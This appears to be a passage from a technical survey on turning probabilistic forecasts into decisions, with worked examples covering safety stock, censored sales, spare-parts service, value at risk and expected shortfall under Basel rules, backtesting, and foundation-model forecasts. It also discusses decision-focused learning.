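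A fill-rate target has its own weaknesses. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues note that a product restocked weekly can reach a 98% fill rate and still run slightly short repeatedly, which makes customers think the supplier is unreliable. At the other extreme, if one production run covers 60 weeks of demand, a 98% fill rate allows a shortage of more than a week's demand at the end of each run. Their method caps the expected shortage at one week's demand.

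A firm that promises complete orders needs a stricter measure than how often each part is in stock. If an order contains five different parts, and each is in stock 90% of the time independently of the others, the firm can complete only 59% of such orders.

### Sales are not demand

These calculations start from past demand, but most shops record only sales. If ten customers each want a light switch and the shelf holds five, the till records five sales. Statisticians call such data censored, because the shop knows only that demand was at least five.

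Forecasting demand from recorded sales can keep a shop understocked. Suppose the shop stocks two units every morning and records no sales on 40% of days, one sale on 20% and two on 40%. Recorded sales average 1.0, although true demand averages 1.8, and their 0.9 quantile is 2. A manager who applies the newsvendor rule to these sales will order 2 again and keep paying 8.20 a day instead of 5.70. Checking the forecast against sales won't reveal the problem, because both come from the same truncated records.

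Leaving out the days when the shop sold out makes the underestimate of demand worse, because those are the days with the highest demand. With five units on the shelf, the shop sells out on the 15% of days when customers want five or ten. Average sales are 0.94 on the remaining days, compared with 1.55 over all days.

A better approach is to keep those days but treat them as "five or more" when fitting the distribution. The shop can then estimate correctly that demand reaches five on 15% of days. But to learn how often customers want ten, it has to stock ten on some days or ask customers what they wanted. Researchers also need records of when products ran out, which *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025) provides for fresh food.

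Szabłowski (2026), the winner of a 2025 stock-planning contest, dealt with a simpler version of the problem in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*. The data were weekly sales for 599 store-product combinations, with a flag for weeks without stock. About 11% of the weeks had the flag, and their recorded sales were always zero. He treated these sales as missing so that the model wouldn't learn zero demand from empty shelves. This is right for weeks that began with no stock. But a week in which a product sold out on Thursday has positive sales and therefore no flag, so its sales still understate demand.

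### Do more accurate forecasts give better stock levels?

For products with steady demand, more accurate forecasting methods usually require less safety stock. Petropoulos and colleagues ran eleven forecasting methods through an order-up-to policy on 334 monthly industrial series from the M3 forecasting competition. They set safety stock using the standard deviation of past errors in forecasting lead-time demand. MAPA, which combines forecasts made at several time scales, was one of the most accurate methods and had the smallest variance of lead-time errors. With a 12-month lead time, that variance was less than half the variance for Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend. Because safety stock is proportional to the standard deviation, Holt's method would need roughly 46% more of it.

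Studies of Walmart's daily sales from the M5 competition find a weaker link between forecast accuracy and inventory performance. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, tested quantile forecasts from popular methods with several order-up-to policies. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing a sale or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method wasn't necessarily the best for stock control, especially with short lead times and slow-selling products.

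The critical ratio, which is the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one unit left over, determines which quantile of predicted demand the shop should order. If the two costs are equal, the shop needs the median, which most accuracy measures reward. If shortages cost much more than leftovers, it needs a high quantile, and average accuracy is of little help in judging how well a model forecasts that quantile.

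*Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Forecasting Models by Multi-Echelon Inventory Cost* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026) used the same M5 data to forecast sales of one group of food products in California, charging 5 for each unit short and 1 for each left over. With the best model, a neural network, the inventory cost was 3.67 a day, 18.7% less than with a forecast that repeated the previous day's sales.

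But they set each order equal to the point forecast, with no safety stock, so the best model filled only 63% of demand. The critical ratio for these costs is 0.83, so each order should have been much larger. At the same costs, raising the light switch order from its median of 1 to its 0.83 quantile of 3 would cut the expected cost by 30%, from 6.40 to 4.50. The light switch is a different product, but this suggests that the choice of quantile could matter more than the choice of model.

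The models' ranking also depended partly on how high they tended to forecast. A second neural network had a lower average error than the winner, and also a lower cost when a shortage cost 2 instead of 5. The winner left slightly more stock unsold but ran short slightly less, which made it cheaper when a shortage cost 5.

Both M5 studies also treat recorded sales as demand, so their simulations leave out the demand of customers who found a Walmart shelf empty and left with nothing.

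### Accurate forecasts and missing spare parts

*Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) compared 38 forecasting methods on 3,828 parts from a company that supplies spare parts under contract, and replayed 20,330 real orders. An order counted as filled only if every part in it was available. On average, parts had no demand in 70% of months, and deliveries took six months. Each method supplied a mean and a measure of spread, and the textbook formula turned them into order-up-to levels, with the same safety factor for all methods.

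The more accurate methods tended to give worse service. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of complete orders was −0.555, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.26. Here are some of the methods, with stock measured relative to that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last month's demand:

| Method | Complete orders | Stock held |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (foundation model) | 54% | 0.37 |
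| Weighted moving average | 56% | 0.96 |
| Naive forecast | 63% | 1.00 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 77% | 1.16 |
| Croston (for slow sellers) | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA (for slow sellers) | 91% | 1.49 |

The weighted moving average had the lowest error. Chin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the direction of the errors. Their accuracy measure is based on absolute error, which rewards forecasts near the median, and for a part with rare, large orders the median is far below the mean. In a sample of 500 parts, TimesFM underestimated a year's demand by 8.3 units per part, and Croston's method overestimated it by 8.9. Because the protection period was seven months, underestimating monthly demand by one unit lowers the order-up-to level by seven units.

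Some of the result reflects how much stock each method held. When each method used the safety factor that minimised its own costs, the correlation weakened to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant. But even with the largest safety factor tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average completed only 57% to 63% of orders, while the methods that forecast too high completed 97% to 98%.

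They also replaced the formula with a quantile of each method's own distribution of lead-time demand. This test used a different measure, the share of months with demand in which the stock covered all of it. The correlation strengthened from −0.59 with the formula to −0.70 with the quantile, so the normal assumption wasn't the cause.

The study ranked the methods by the accuracy of their point forecasts throughout, so it doesn't show that better distributions give worse service. A distribution with too much probability near zero can have a very accurate median but a 0.8 quantile that is much too low.

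One experiment in the study shows how quantile ordering can fail even with a reasonable distribution. The forecast combined the chance of any demand with the likely size of an order. For 61% of the parts, the 0.7 quantile was zero, so the policy stocked nothing. If customers want a part in only one period out of four, an empty shelf gives a 75% chance of no stockout but fills no demand. A firm that cares about filling orders should base its target on orders filled.

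Chin and colleagues also found a correction for the foundation model Chronos-2 that requires no retraining. Before forecasting, the model rescales each history by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When most months have no demand, that mean is close to zero. For a typical part, it was about a fifth of the average in months with demand. The correction instead uses the mean and standard deviation of only the months with demand.

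Chronos-2's forecast error rose by 14%, but its average bias almost vanished, and the share of complete orders rose from 54% to 63%, which only matched the naive forecast. In a related test, the change raised the average forecast of lead-time demand from 6.5 to 8.9 units, so much of the improvement probably came from holding more stock.

These results come from one company and don't carry over to steadier products. The correlation between accuracy and service was only −0.17 on a public set of spare-parts data, and it was +0.36 on M5 data.

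### Forecasts that keep changing

The forecast for a given week can change several times before the week arrives, and each change may lead a planner to cancel an order or rush another one. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a seller who could order three periods ahead and then revise the order twice, at increasing cost. It compares two forecasters with the same CRPS at every step: a stable one that started too high or too low and moved steadily towards the truth, and an unstable one that alternated between too high and too low.

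The seller earned 0.8% to 3.5% more with the stable forecasts, and the percentage gain was larger when profit margins were low. The gain disappeared if the seller waited until the last moment to order, because the two final forecasts were equally good. But waiting was a poor strategy, earning 151 per period with high margins, compared with at least 162 when the seller ordered early and revised.

The researchers then trained a network with a penalty for changing its forecasts. On M5 products, the penalty reduced the changes between successive forecasts by 60% and made CRPS 0.5% worse. They didn't measure inventory costs on these products, so the profit figures come only from the simulation, which they built to make instability expensive. Still, the simulation shows that computing CRPS separately for each forecast can miss instability that costs a planner money.

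### Why planners keep simple rules

The spare-parts company in Chin and colleagues' study plans its stock with moving averages in a spreadsheet or business software, as much of its industry does. Its planners must be able to explain and audit each order and adjust the policy for each fleet of equipment they support. A long simulation or a network that outputs order quantities directly is harder to check. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues give similar reasons for their method. A manager can see how bias or a long tail changes the safety stock, which may make planners less likely to override it, and the method fits into companies' existing software.

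Simple rules can also do very well. Szabłowski won the contest he entered with point forecasts and a safety buffer set by a short formula. Each unit short cost 1, and holding a unit for a week cost 0.2, so the critical ratio was 0.83 and the matching safety factor from the normal distribution was 0.97. He multiplied this factor by the square root of the forecast and by a constant chosen to minimise total cost on past weeks. The order was the forecast plus this buffer, minus the stock he expected to have when the delivery arrived.

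The total cost was 13.2% lower than that of the contest's benchmark, a moving average with four weeks' cover. Both the forecasts and the ordering rule differed from the benchmark's, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* (Theodorou and Spiliotis, 2023) found with M5 data that more accurate forecasts generally lowered inventory costs, but optimising the ordering policy could save even more.

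Szabłowski kept forecasting and ordering separate partly so that he could see which of them needed work. A single model trained on inventory cost would have hidden this. He says that in a real business he would replace the safety factor, which assumes normally distributed errors, with quantiles from past errors or a probabilistic forecast, since errors for slow sellers are rarely normal. That would change only how the shop calculates its target stock. The order would still be the target minus the stock the shop expects to have, which a planner can check by hand.

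## How does a predictive distribution yield measures of financial risk?

A bank that holds shares, bonds and loans needs enough capital to absorb its losses, much as a shop needs enough stock for its busy days. Both can read the amount off the upper tail of a predictive distribution. The bank's distribution is of the loss on its holdings over a stated period, with gains counted as negative losses.

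Value at risk (VaR) is a high quantile of the predictive distribution of losses. If the one-day 95% VaR is $5 million, there is at least a 95% chance that tomorrow's loss will be no more than $5 million. Expected shortfall (ES) at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Suppose the light switch's table now describes tomorrow's loss on one investment, with a 40% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing 10. The chance of losing 5 or less is 95%, so the 95% VaR is 5. The worst 5% of cases all lose 10, so the 95% ES is 10. If the largest possible loss were 100 instead of 10, the VaR would still be 5 but the ES would be 100.

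### From sampled losses to two numbers

The bank's model draws a joint scenario for all the prices that affect a portfolio's value. The bank revalues every holding in that scenario and adds up the changes to get one sampled loss. It repeats this M times, sorts the losses, and takes their sample quantile at level q as the VaR. The ES is the average of the (1 − q)M largest losses. If (1 − q)M isn't a whole number, the smallest loss included is weighted by the fractional part.

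Suppose 40 draws of the investment's loss give 0 seventeen times, 1 eight times, 2 five times, 3 four times, 5 five times and 10 once. Ordered from smallest to largest, the 38th loss is 5, which is the VaR. The two largest losses are 5 and 10, so the estimated ES is 7.5. This is below the true 10 because the worst loss came up once instead of the expected twice. With 1,000 draws, the estimated ES is the average of the 50 largest losses, and its expected value is about 9.7.

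Some papers define ES as the average of all losses at or beyond the VaR. This gives the same answer for continuous losses, but here it would include the 10% chance of losing exactly 5 and give 6.67.

### Why a point forecast of returns can't give either

Two shares might have normally distributed returns tomorrow with the same mean of zero but standard deviations of 1% and 3%. Their 99% VaRs are then 2.3% and 7.0%, although the best point forecast for both is zero. Daily returns are so hard to predict that the best point forecast stays near zero in both calm markets and crises.

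He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, compared forecasts of monthly returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1871 to 2023. They combined four neural networks with three kinds of output: a point forecast, a normal distribution and a mixture of four normal distributions. A statistical test found no significant differences in squared error among the 12 combinations. On CRPS, the mixtures beat the point forecasts by about 3.7 percentage points on average, even after the researchers had added a normal spread to the point forecasts. Nominal 90% intervals contained about 96% of outcomes for the point forecasts and 88% to 93% for the mixtures. The gain is modest, and He and Zhang report that their mixture had trouble at the 99% VaR, where a bank would most want it to be accurate.

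A bank can also use historical simulation, which applies the returns of, say, the last 250 days to today's holdings and takes the quantile of the resulting losses. This method assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but it reacts slowly, because a crisis that began last week accounts for only five of the 250 days.

### When two risks look worse than one

Suppose a bank holds two independent investments, each with the light switch's loss distribution. As with the two stores' sales, the 0.95 quantile of the total is 11, so the 95% VaR of the pair is more than 5 + 5. The worst 5% of cases for the total consist of:

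| Total loss | Probability counted | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.00 |
| 15 | 1.00% | 3.00 |
| 13 | 1.00% | 2.60 |
| 12 | 1.50% | 3.60 |
| 11 | 1.25% (of 2%) | 2.75 |
| | 5% | 12.95 |

The ES is 12.95, much less than 10 + 10.

Suppose the investor doubles the first investment instead of adding a second. The loss is then 0, 2, 4, 6, 10 or 20, with a 95% VaR of 10 and an ES of 20. The doubled investment has a slightly lower VaR than the diversified pair (10 against 11), but it loses 20 on one day in 20, while the pair does so on one day in 400. A trader with a VaR limit would therefore have a reason to choose the concentrated bet.

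This happens because VaR does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. A single investment has a 5% chance of losing 10, so its 95% VaR excludes that loss. With two, the chance that at least one loses 10 is 9.75%, so the 95% VaR of the pair includes it. At the 97.5% level the effect reverses, since each investment alone has a VaR of 10 and the pair has a VaR of 12, less than the sum of 20.

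ES can't penalise diversification in this way. In the worst 5% of cases for the total, each investment's average loss is at most its average loss in its own worst 5% of cases. Adding the two averages for the total's worst cases gives the ES of the total, which is therefore at most the sum of the separate ES figures. VaR doesn't penalise diversification when losses are normally distributed, so this objection to VaR matters most for skewed risks with occasional large losses, such as loans that are usually repaid in full but sometimes default.

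### Basel's move from VaR to ES

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, used 99% VaR to set the capital that banks hold against trading losses. Its Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB) moves the focus to 97.5% ES (Jheng, Tak and colleagues, 2026, *Can Foundation Models Manage Risk?*).

For a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% ES is 2.34, so a bank with normal losses would need almost the same capital under either measure. The difference is larger with heavier tails. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the VaR is 2.62 standard deviations and the ES is 2.91, so a bank with such losses would need 11% more capital under ES.

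The change applies only to banks that calculate capital with their own models. Other banks use a standardised approach, in which regulators supply the formula and the bank's predictive distribution plays no part. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS already operate under the new rules and chose the standardised approach. Both banks hoped their regulators would follow the softer rules proposed in the United States.

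The US proposal has no implementation deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). In April the United Kingdom was still reviewing the American and European proposals before settling its rules for internal models (Devasabai, 2026, *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*). The European Union granted temporary relief in June, but Bautzer (2026) found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the relief had done little to encourage banks to use their own models.

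The European Commission is preparing permanent changes. On December 3, Wilkes reported that dealers wanted the standardised formula to recognise diversification across asset classes (*EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026). Wilkes also reported that risk managers expect the reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly (*FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, 2026).

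### Losses over several days

A bank may need several days to sell a large holding, so it also needs the distribution of its loss over that time. A common shortcut multiplies the one-day VaR by the square root of the number of days. Like the textbook safety-stock formula, it assumes independent, normally distributed daily values with the same variance, in this case returns. It also assumes that their mean is zero.

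The light switch investment's outcomes aren't normally distributed, so the square-root-of-time shortcut gives the wrong two-day VaR. The total over two independent days has the same distribution as the total of two independent investments, so the two-day 95% VaR is 11, while the shortcut gives 5 × √2, or about 7.1.

Real markets also break the assumption of constant variance, because large moves tend to follow large moves. GARCH, the standard family of volatility models, represents this by updating the variance every day. The series behind the volatile asset in Gneiting's simulation followed one such rule:

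σ²(tomorrow) = 0.05 + 0.20 × (today's return)² + 0.75 × σ²(today).

In this example, the variance returns slowly to a long-run value of 1. If tomorrow's standard deviation is 2, twice the usual level, volatility will probably fall, and the ten-day standard deviation is 5.8. The shortcut of multiplying tomorrow's figure by √10 gives 6.3. If tomorrow's standard deviation is 0.6, volatility will probably rise, and the correct ten-day figure is 2.2, while the shortcut gives 1.9. The shortcut therefore leads to too little capital when markets are quiet. The ten-day total also has heavier tails than a normal distribution, even if each day's shock is normal, because a large loss on the first day makes the following days more volatile.

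Simulating paths deals with both problems. If the standard deviation starts at 1 and the first shock is −2, the first day's return is −2. The variance for the second day becomes 0.05 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.75 = 1.6. A second shock of −1 then gives a return of −1.26, so the two-day loss is 3.26, compared with 3 if the variance had stayed constant. The bank continues to day ten, repeats the process several thousand times, and calculates the VaR and ES from the ten-day totals.

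Perez-Diaz and colleagues give five-day value at risk (VaR) as an example of a quantity that separate daily distributions can't determine. The simple copula that did well on the benchmarks would be a poor way to join those distributions, because returns on consecutive days are almost uncorrelated. They depend on each other through the size of the moves, regardless of direction.

### Counting exceptions

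Nobody observes the true VaR, so banks and supervisors count exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the forecast VaR. A bank with a correct 99% VaR should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. Basel's traffic-light system puts a model with up to four exceptions in the green zone and one with five to nine in the yellow zone, where the supervisor may require extra capital. A model with ten or more is in the red zone, and the supervisor rejects it.

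A year of data gives only a rough test of a model. A correct model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, and a model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate has a 44% chance of staying in it.

The Kupiec test compares the number of exceptions over a period with the expected number. The Christoffersen test also checks whether exceptions come in clusters, which would mean that the VaR doesn't rise when markets become turbulent. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) shows why both tests matter. It used a GARCH model to simulate the general behaviour of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, without conditioning on recent market conditions. Over 572 later days there were six exceptions to the 99% VaR, close to the expected 5.7, but they were so clustered that the test of independence decisively rejected the model.

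Counting also ignores the size of the losses. Exceptions of $6 million and $600 million count the same.

### Why ES needs VaR to be scored

Pinball loss can rank competing VaR forecasts, but Gneiting showed that ES, also called conditional value at risk, has no scoring function of its own, because a mixture of two distributions with the same ES can have a different ES. For example, the light switch investment has a 95% ES of 10, as does an investment that loses 20 with a probability of 2.5% and otherwise loses nothing. A fifty-fifty mixture of their distributions has a 95% ES of 11.25.

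Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and ES can be scored as a pair. To see why, take a VaR forecast v and a loss y, and calculate

v + (y − v)⁺ / 0.05,

where (y − v)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds v, or zero if it doesn't. For the light switch investment with v = 5, this is 5 on 95% of days and 105 on the days that lose 10, so its mean is 10. That is the ES. Once v is right, the ES is just a mean, and means can be scored. If v is wrong, the mean is too high. With v = 3, for example, it is 14.

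One widely used score for the pair, with e as the ES forecast, is

S = (1/e) × [v + (y − v)⁺ / 0.05] + ln e − 1.

The score's expected value is 2.30 when the forecaster reports the correct VaR of 5 and ES of 10. It rises to 2.35 if the reported ES is 7.5 instead, and to 2.70 if the reported VaR is 3. Researchers now use such scores to compare models, as in *A dynamic factor semiparametric model for VaR and expected shortfall* (2026).

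Scores from ordinary days still provide little information about forecast quality. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that the difference between two forecasters' scores is known in advance except on days when the loss exceeds at least one of their VaRs. In a sample with no such days, the score favours the less cautious forecaster. At the 97.5% level, a year contains about six informative days, so ten years of data contain only about 60.

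*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) instead tests the ES forecast in a way that resembles a series of bets against the bank. For the light switch investment, a tester might multiply a running total by 0.95 on every ordinary day and by 1.95 on every day with a loss of 10. If the forecast is right, the average factor is 1, so the total doesn't tend to grow. A very large total is evidence that the ES forecast is too low. The paper's version uses the smallest total over all the VaR values that could go with the ES forecast, so the bank doesn't have to supply a VaR forecast.

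### The missing tail in pretrained models

Many time-series foundation models output only the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. The lowest of these quantiles of a return gives a 90% VaR, far short of the 99% and 97.5% levels that regulators use, so the bank has to guess the rest of the tail. This guess matters more for ES than for a single quantile. The normal and Student's t distributions compared earlier have the same 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, but the 97.5% ES is 2.34 for the normal and 3.94 for the Student's t, in units of the normal's standard deviation.

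Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024), in *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, tested the first version of TimesFM on daily returns of the S&P 100 index and 91 of its shares, over 2,268 days from 2015 to 2023. Without further training, TimesFM could produce only the 90% VaR, and it did significantly worse than the best volatility models. The researchers then trained it further on returns from 2005 to 2014, with outputs at the 99%, 97.5%, 95% and 90% VaR levels.

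The adapted model's exception counts were among the closest to the expected number at every level. At 99%, its ratio of actual to expected exceptions was on average 0.096 closer to 1 than that of GAS, a model that updates the VaR directly after each return. But it was only 0.020 closer than that of historical simulation, the simplest method, and this difference wasn't significant. The adapted model and GAS had about equal pinball loss.

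### Tests against volatility models in 2026

Jheng and colleagues tested three newer models, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0, without further training. They used ten daily series, consisting of a stock index and an exchange rate for each of Romania, Poland, Czechia, Hungary and Bulgaria, with a test period from 2018 to 2025. For the first two models, they fitted a Student's t distribution to the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 and calculated VaR and ES from the fitted distribution. For Moirai, they used 1,000 samples. The main comparison model was GJR-GARCH, a version of GARCH in which falling prices raise volatility more than rising prices do.

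They also corrected each foundation model's VaR with conformal prediction, shifting it by a low quantile of its last 250 errors. The table gives averages over the ten series. The ES score compares total losses beyond the VaR with the total implied by the ES forecasts. It is zero if the two match and −0.5 if the losses are 50% larger than implied.

| Model | Exceptions to the 99% VaR (target 1%) | ES score at 97.5% (target 0) | Worst series |
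|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.6% | −0.48 | −1.04 |
| GJR-GARCH | 1.6% | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.1% | −0.71 | −7.08 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.4% | −0.84 | −5.94 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.5% | −1.18 | −9.40 |
| Chronos-2, corrected | 1.6% | 0.23 | −0.30 |
| TimesFM 2.5, corrected | 1.6% | −0.65 | −2.11 |
| Moirai 2.0, corrected | 1.4% | −0.55 | −2.19 |

Chronos-2 was in Basel's green zone 90% of the time, the same as GJR-GARCH, and the corrected version of Chronos-2 was in it 96.7% of the time. Jheng and colleagues conclude that the correction is critical for using foundation models in risk management.

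The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The correction moved Chronos-2's average exception rate further from 1%, and raised the rate for the Polish zloty from 0.5% to 3.6%. The published rates for corrected Chronos-2 are all multiples of roughly 1/150 for the stock indices and 1/167 for the currencies, which suggests that each was calculated from only about 150 to 170 days, with between one and six exceptions. The rates for GJR-GARCH are consistent with a test of about 2,000 days.

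The poor ES scores of the uncorrected models come largely from single series. Without its worst series, Chronos-2's average score would be almost exactly zero, better than that of GJR-GARCH. Bad data may have contributed. The dollar–lev exchange rate in the study includes one-day moves of about 40% in each direction, which are almost certainly errors in the price records, since Bulgaria pegged the lev to the euro throughout.

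The test covered only one-day losses, so it did not evaluate the multi-day ES that the Basel rules require. A model can also forecast extreme quantiles directly, without a fitted tail. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* did this with Chronos-2 at the 0.01 and 0.99 levels, but the errors there were large. Even accurate quantiles at those levels would not be enough to calculate ES, which also depends on the losses beyond them.

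Banks can take only a volatility forecast from a pretrained model and add a heavy-tailed distribution themselves, so they don't rely on the model for the tail. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared volatility forecasts from nine foundation models, used without further training, with those from eight econometric models. The data covered 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, at horizons of one, five and 22 days. As a group, the foundation models did no better than the econometric models.

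Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest of the foundation models, was the only one to beat the leading econometric model at every horizon, and its advantage one day ahead was 1.6%. The foundation models differed from one another by far more than that, and the worst had a loss 54% higher than the econometric model's. Several had a lower squared error than the econometric model but forecast a lower variance. If a variance forecast is too low, losses will exceed the value at risk (VaR) built on it too often.

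## Does a better forecast distribution lead to better decisions?

Whatever a user's costs are, the true distribution leads to decisions at least as good on average as those from any other forecast based on the same information. But every real forecast has errors, and a score such as the CRPS counts them across the whole distribution, while an error costs the user money only if it changes what the user does. The better-scoring of two imperfect forecasts can therefore lead to higher costs, as happened with the spare parts.

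### A better score and a higher cost

Suppose two forecasters predict sales of the light switch, and each gets some of the probabilities wrong. As before, each unit short costs 9 and each unit left over costs 1, so the shop orders the 0.9 quantile of whichever forecast it uses.

| | True distribution | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 unit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
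| 2 units | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 units | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 5 units | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 10 units | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected CRPS | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Order | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Expected cost | 5.70 | 6.70 | 5.70 |

Forecast A's only error is to move 7 percentage points of probability from five-unit days to three-unit days. This raises the forecast chance of selling 3 or fewer from 0.85 to 0.92, past the critical ratio of 0.9, so the order drops from 5 to 3 and the expected cost rises by 18%. Forecast B is much further off, since it puts the chance of a day with no sales at 60% when the true figure is 40%. The shop still orders 5, because this error doesn't move the 0.9 quantile.

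A shop that loses 1 for either kind of error would do better with Forecast A. It should order the median, which is 1 unit under Forecast A and 0 under Forecast B, at expected costs of 1.60 and 1.80. Forecast A leads to the wrong order only for shops whose critical ratio is between 0.85 and 0.92, while Forecast B does so for those between 0.40 and 0.70. The CRPS in effect averages the costs of shops with every critical ratio from 0 to 1, so Forecast A scores better. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, point out that every proper score corresponds to the costs of some decision problem. A tester who picks the CRPS therefore also picks a set of costs, perhaps unintentionally.

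Point forecasts have the same problem. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes, one of which always costs 1, while the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather. A least-squares line fits the cost data much better than a rival line does, but a driver who relied on it would switch routes when the measure of conditions reached 4. The rival line gives the right switching point, which is about 1.

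Forecast accuracy limits how bad a decision can be. In problems such as choosing a route, where the total cost is a weighted sum of uncertain costs, the extra cost of acting on a forecast is at most the size of the forecast error times the distance between the two most different decisions. A large enough improvement in the forecast must therefore eventually improve decisions, but a small one, such as the 1.3% between the top two models on GIFT-Eval, might not.

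### Frost, heat and wind power

Raeth and Ludwig tested how much this matters with real weather forecasts. They compared the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model that generates sample forecasts. Each supplied 50 forecasts at a time for Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The researchers then simulated users who always took the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast.

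In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect plants that die below a certain temperature, which ranges from −4°C to 4°C depending on the crop. The two models had similar CRPS for temperature, with the AI model slightly worse at seven and ten days. At 15 days, growers' costs with the AI model's forecasts were up to 15% lower for hardy crops and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones.

In the similar heat task, a city decided whether to protect vulnerable residents at thresholds from 30°C to 38°C. The models again had nearly the same CRPS, but ten days ahead the AI model's costs were up to 9% lower at the high thresholds. It also did better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe, a difference that an average over the whole continent can hide.

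In the third task, a wind farm promises an amount of power and pays a penalty if it falls short. The costs differed little between the models. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the farm chooses among bids across the whole range of output, so errors anywhere in the distribution matter about equally, much as they do for the CRPS.

The evidence that model rankings change with the task is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. The percentages for frost and heat are the largest among many combinations of threshold and cost, so typical differences were smaller, and all the results come from a single year. The researchers invented the cost functions because they found no published ones. They also judged each model against a different record of the actual weather, which could account for some of the differences.

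### Forecasting first or training on the cost

Planning systems usually forecast first and optimise afterwards, an approach that *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes as still dominant in many applications. Developers train the forecaster on a general loss such as the log score, and a separate program finds the action that minimises cost under the forecast.

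Decision-focused learning trains the forecaster on the cost of the decisions instead. For each past day, the model makes a forecast and the program turns it into an order. The developers then calculate what that order would have cost, given actual demand, and adjust the model to reduce that cost.

Training a forecasting model on the cost of the decisions it informs is difficult because most small changes to the forecast don't affect that cost. If the light switch forecast raises the chance of selling 3 or fewer from 0.85 to 0.86, the shop still orders 5 and the cost stays the same. Past 0.9, the order drops to 3. Neural networks learn from how the loss responds to tiny changes, so they get little to learn from here. One remedy is to train on a smoother substitute for the cost. *PolyStepOR* (2026) describes another, which tries changes to the model in several directions, solves the planning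 problem for each and moves towards the cheaper results.

For a single product with fixed costs, the shop can train a network on pinball loss to output the order quantity directly, so quantile training is already a simple form of decision-focused learning.

It might seem obvious that training on the cost must give lower costs. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, show that this depends on how wrong the forecaster's model is. They compare three methods, which in the shop's case would be:

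- Forecasting first, by fitting a distribution to past demand and calculating the best order from it.
- Training on cost, by choosing the version of the same distribution whose orders would have cost least in the past.
- Using no model, by choosing the order that would have cost least in the past.

If the family of distributions is close to the truth, forecasting first has the lowest extra cost on average and using no model has the highest. If the family is badly wrong, the order reverses. Training on cost ranks in the middle in both cases. When the error in the family is about as large as the noise in the data, the best method depends on the problem. These results assume plenty of data.

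A good model helps the shop order the fast seller, which has a mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Suppose demand really is normal and the shop has 100 days of records. If it estimates the mean and standard deviation and calculates the 0.9 quantile from them, its order is typically off by 2.7 units. If it instead chooses the order that would have cost least over those 100 days, which is the 0.9 quantile of the records, the typical error is 3.4 units, because that value depends mostly on a few of the busier days. The extra cost grows with the square of the error, so it averages 0.32 a day for the first method and 0.51 for the second, both small compared with the unavoidable cost of 35.1.

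A bad model can cost far more. When shortages were very expensive, the normal formula's order of 8 light switches cost about twice as much as the best order. The formula's order would stay wrong however much data the shop collected, but with enough records, the order that would have cost least in the past would be the right one.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) had already proved that forecasting first leads to better decisions when the model is right and data are plentiful. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, found that training on cost is better when the model is wrong, and that forecasting first can be better when it is nearly right. Liu attributes this to the cost discarding much of the information in the data, which helps a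 crude model fit what matters for the decision but slows learning for a model that could have used the rest. Modern forecasting networks can represent many more distribution shapes than a two-parameter formula, which favours forecasting first.

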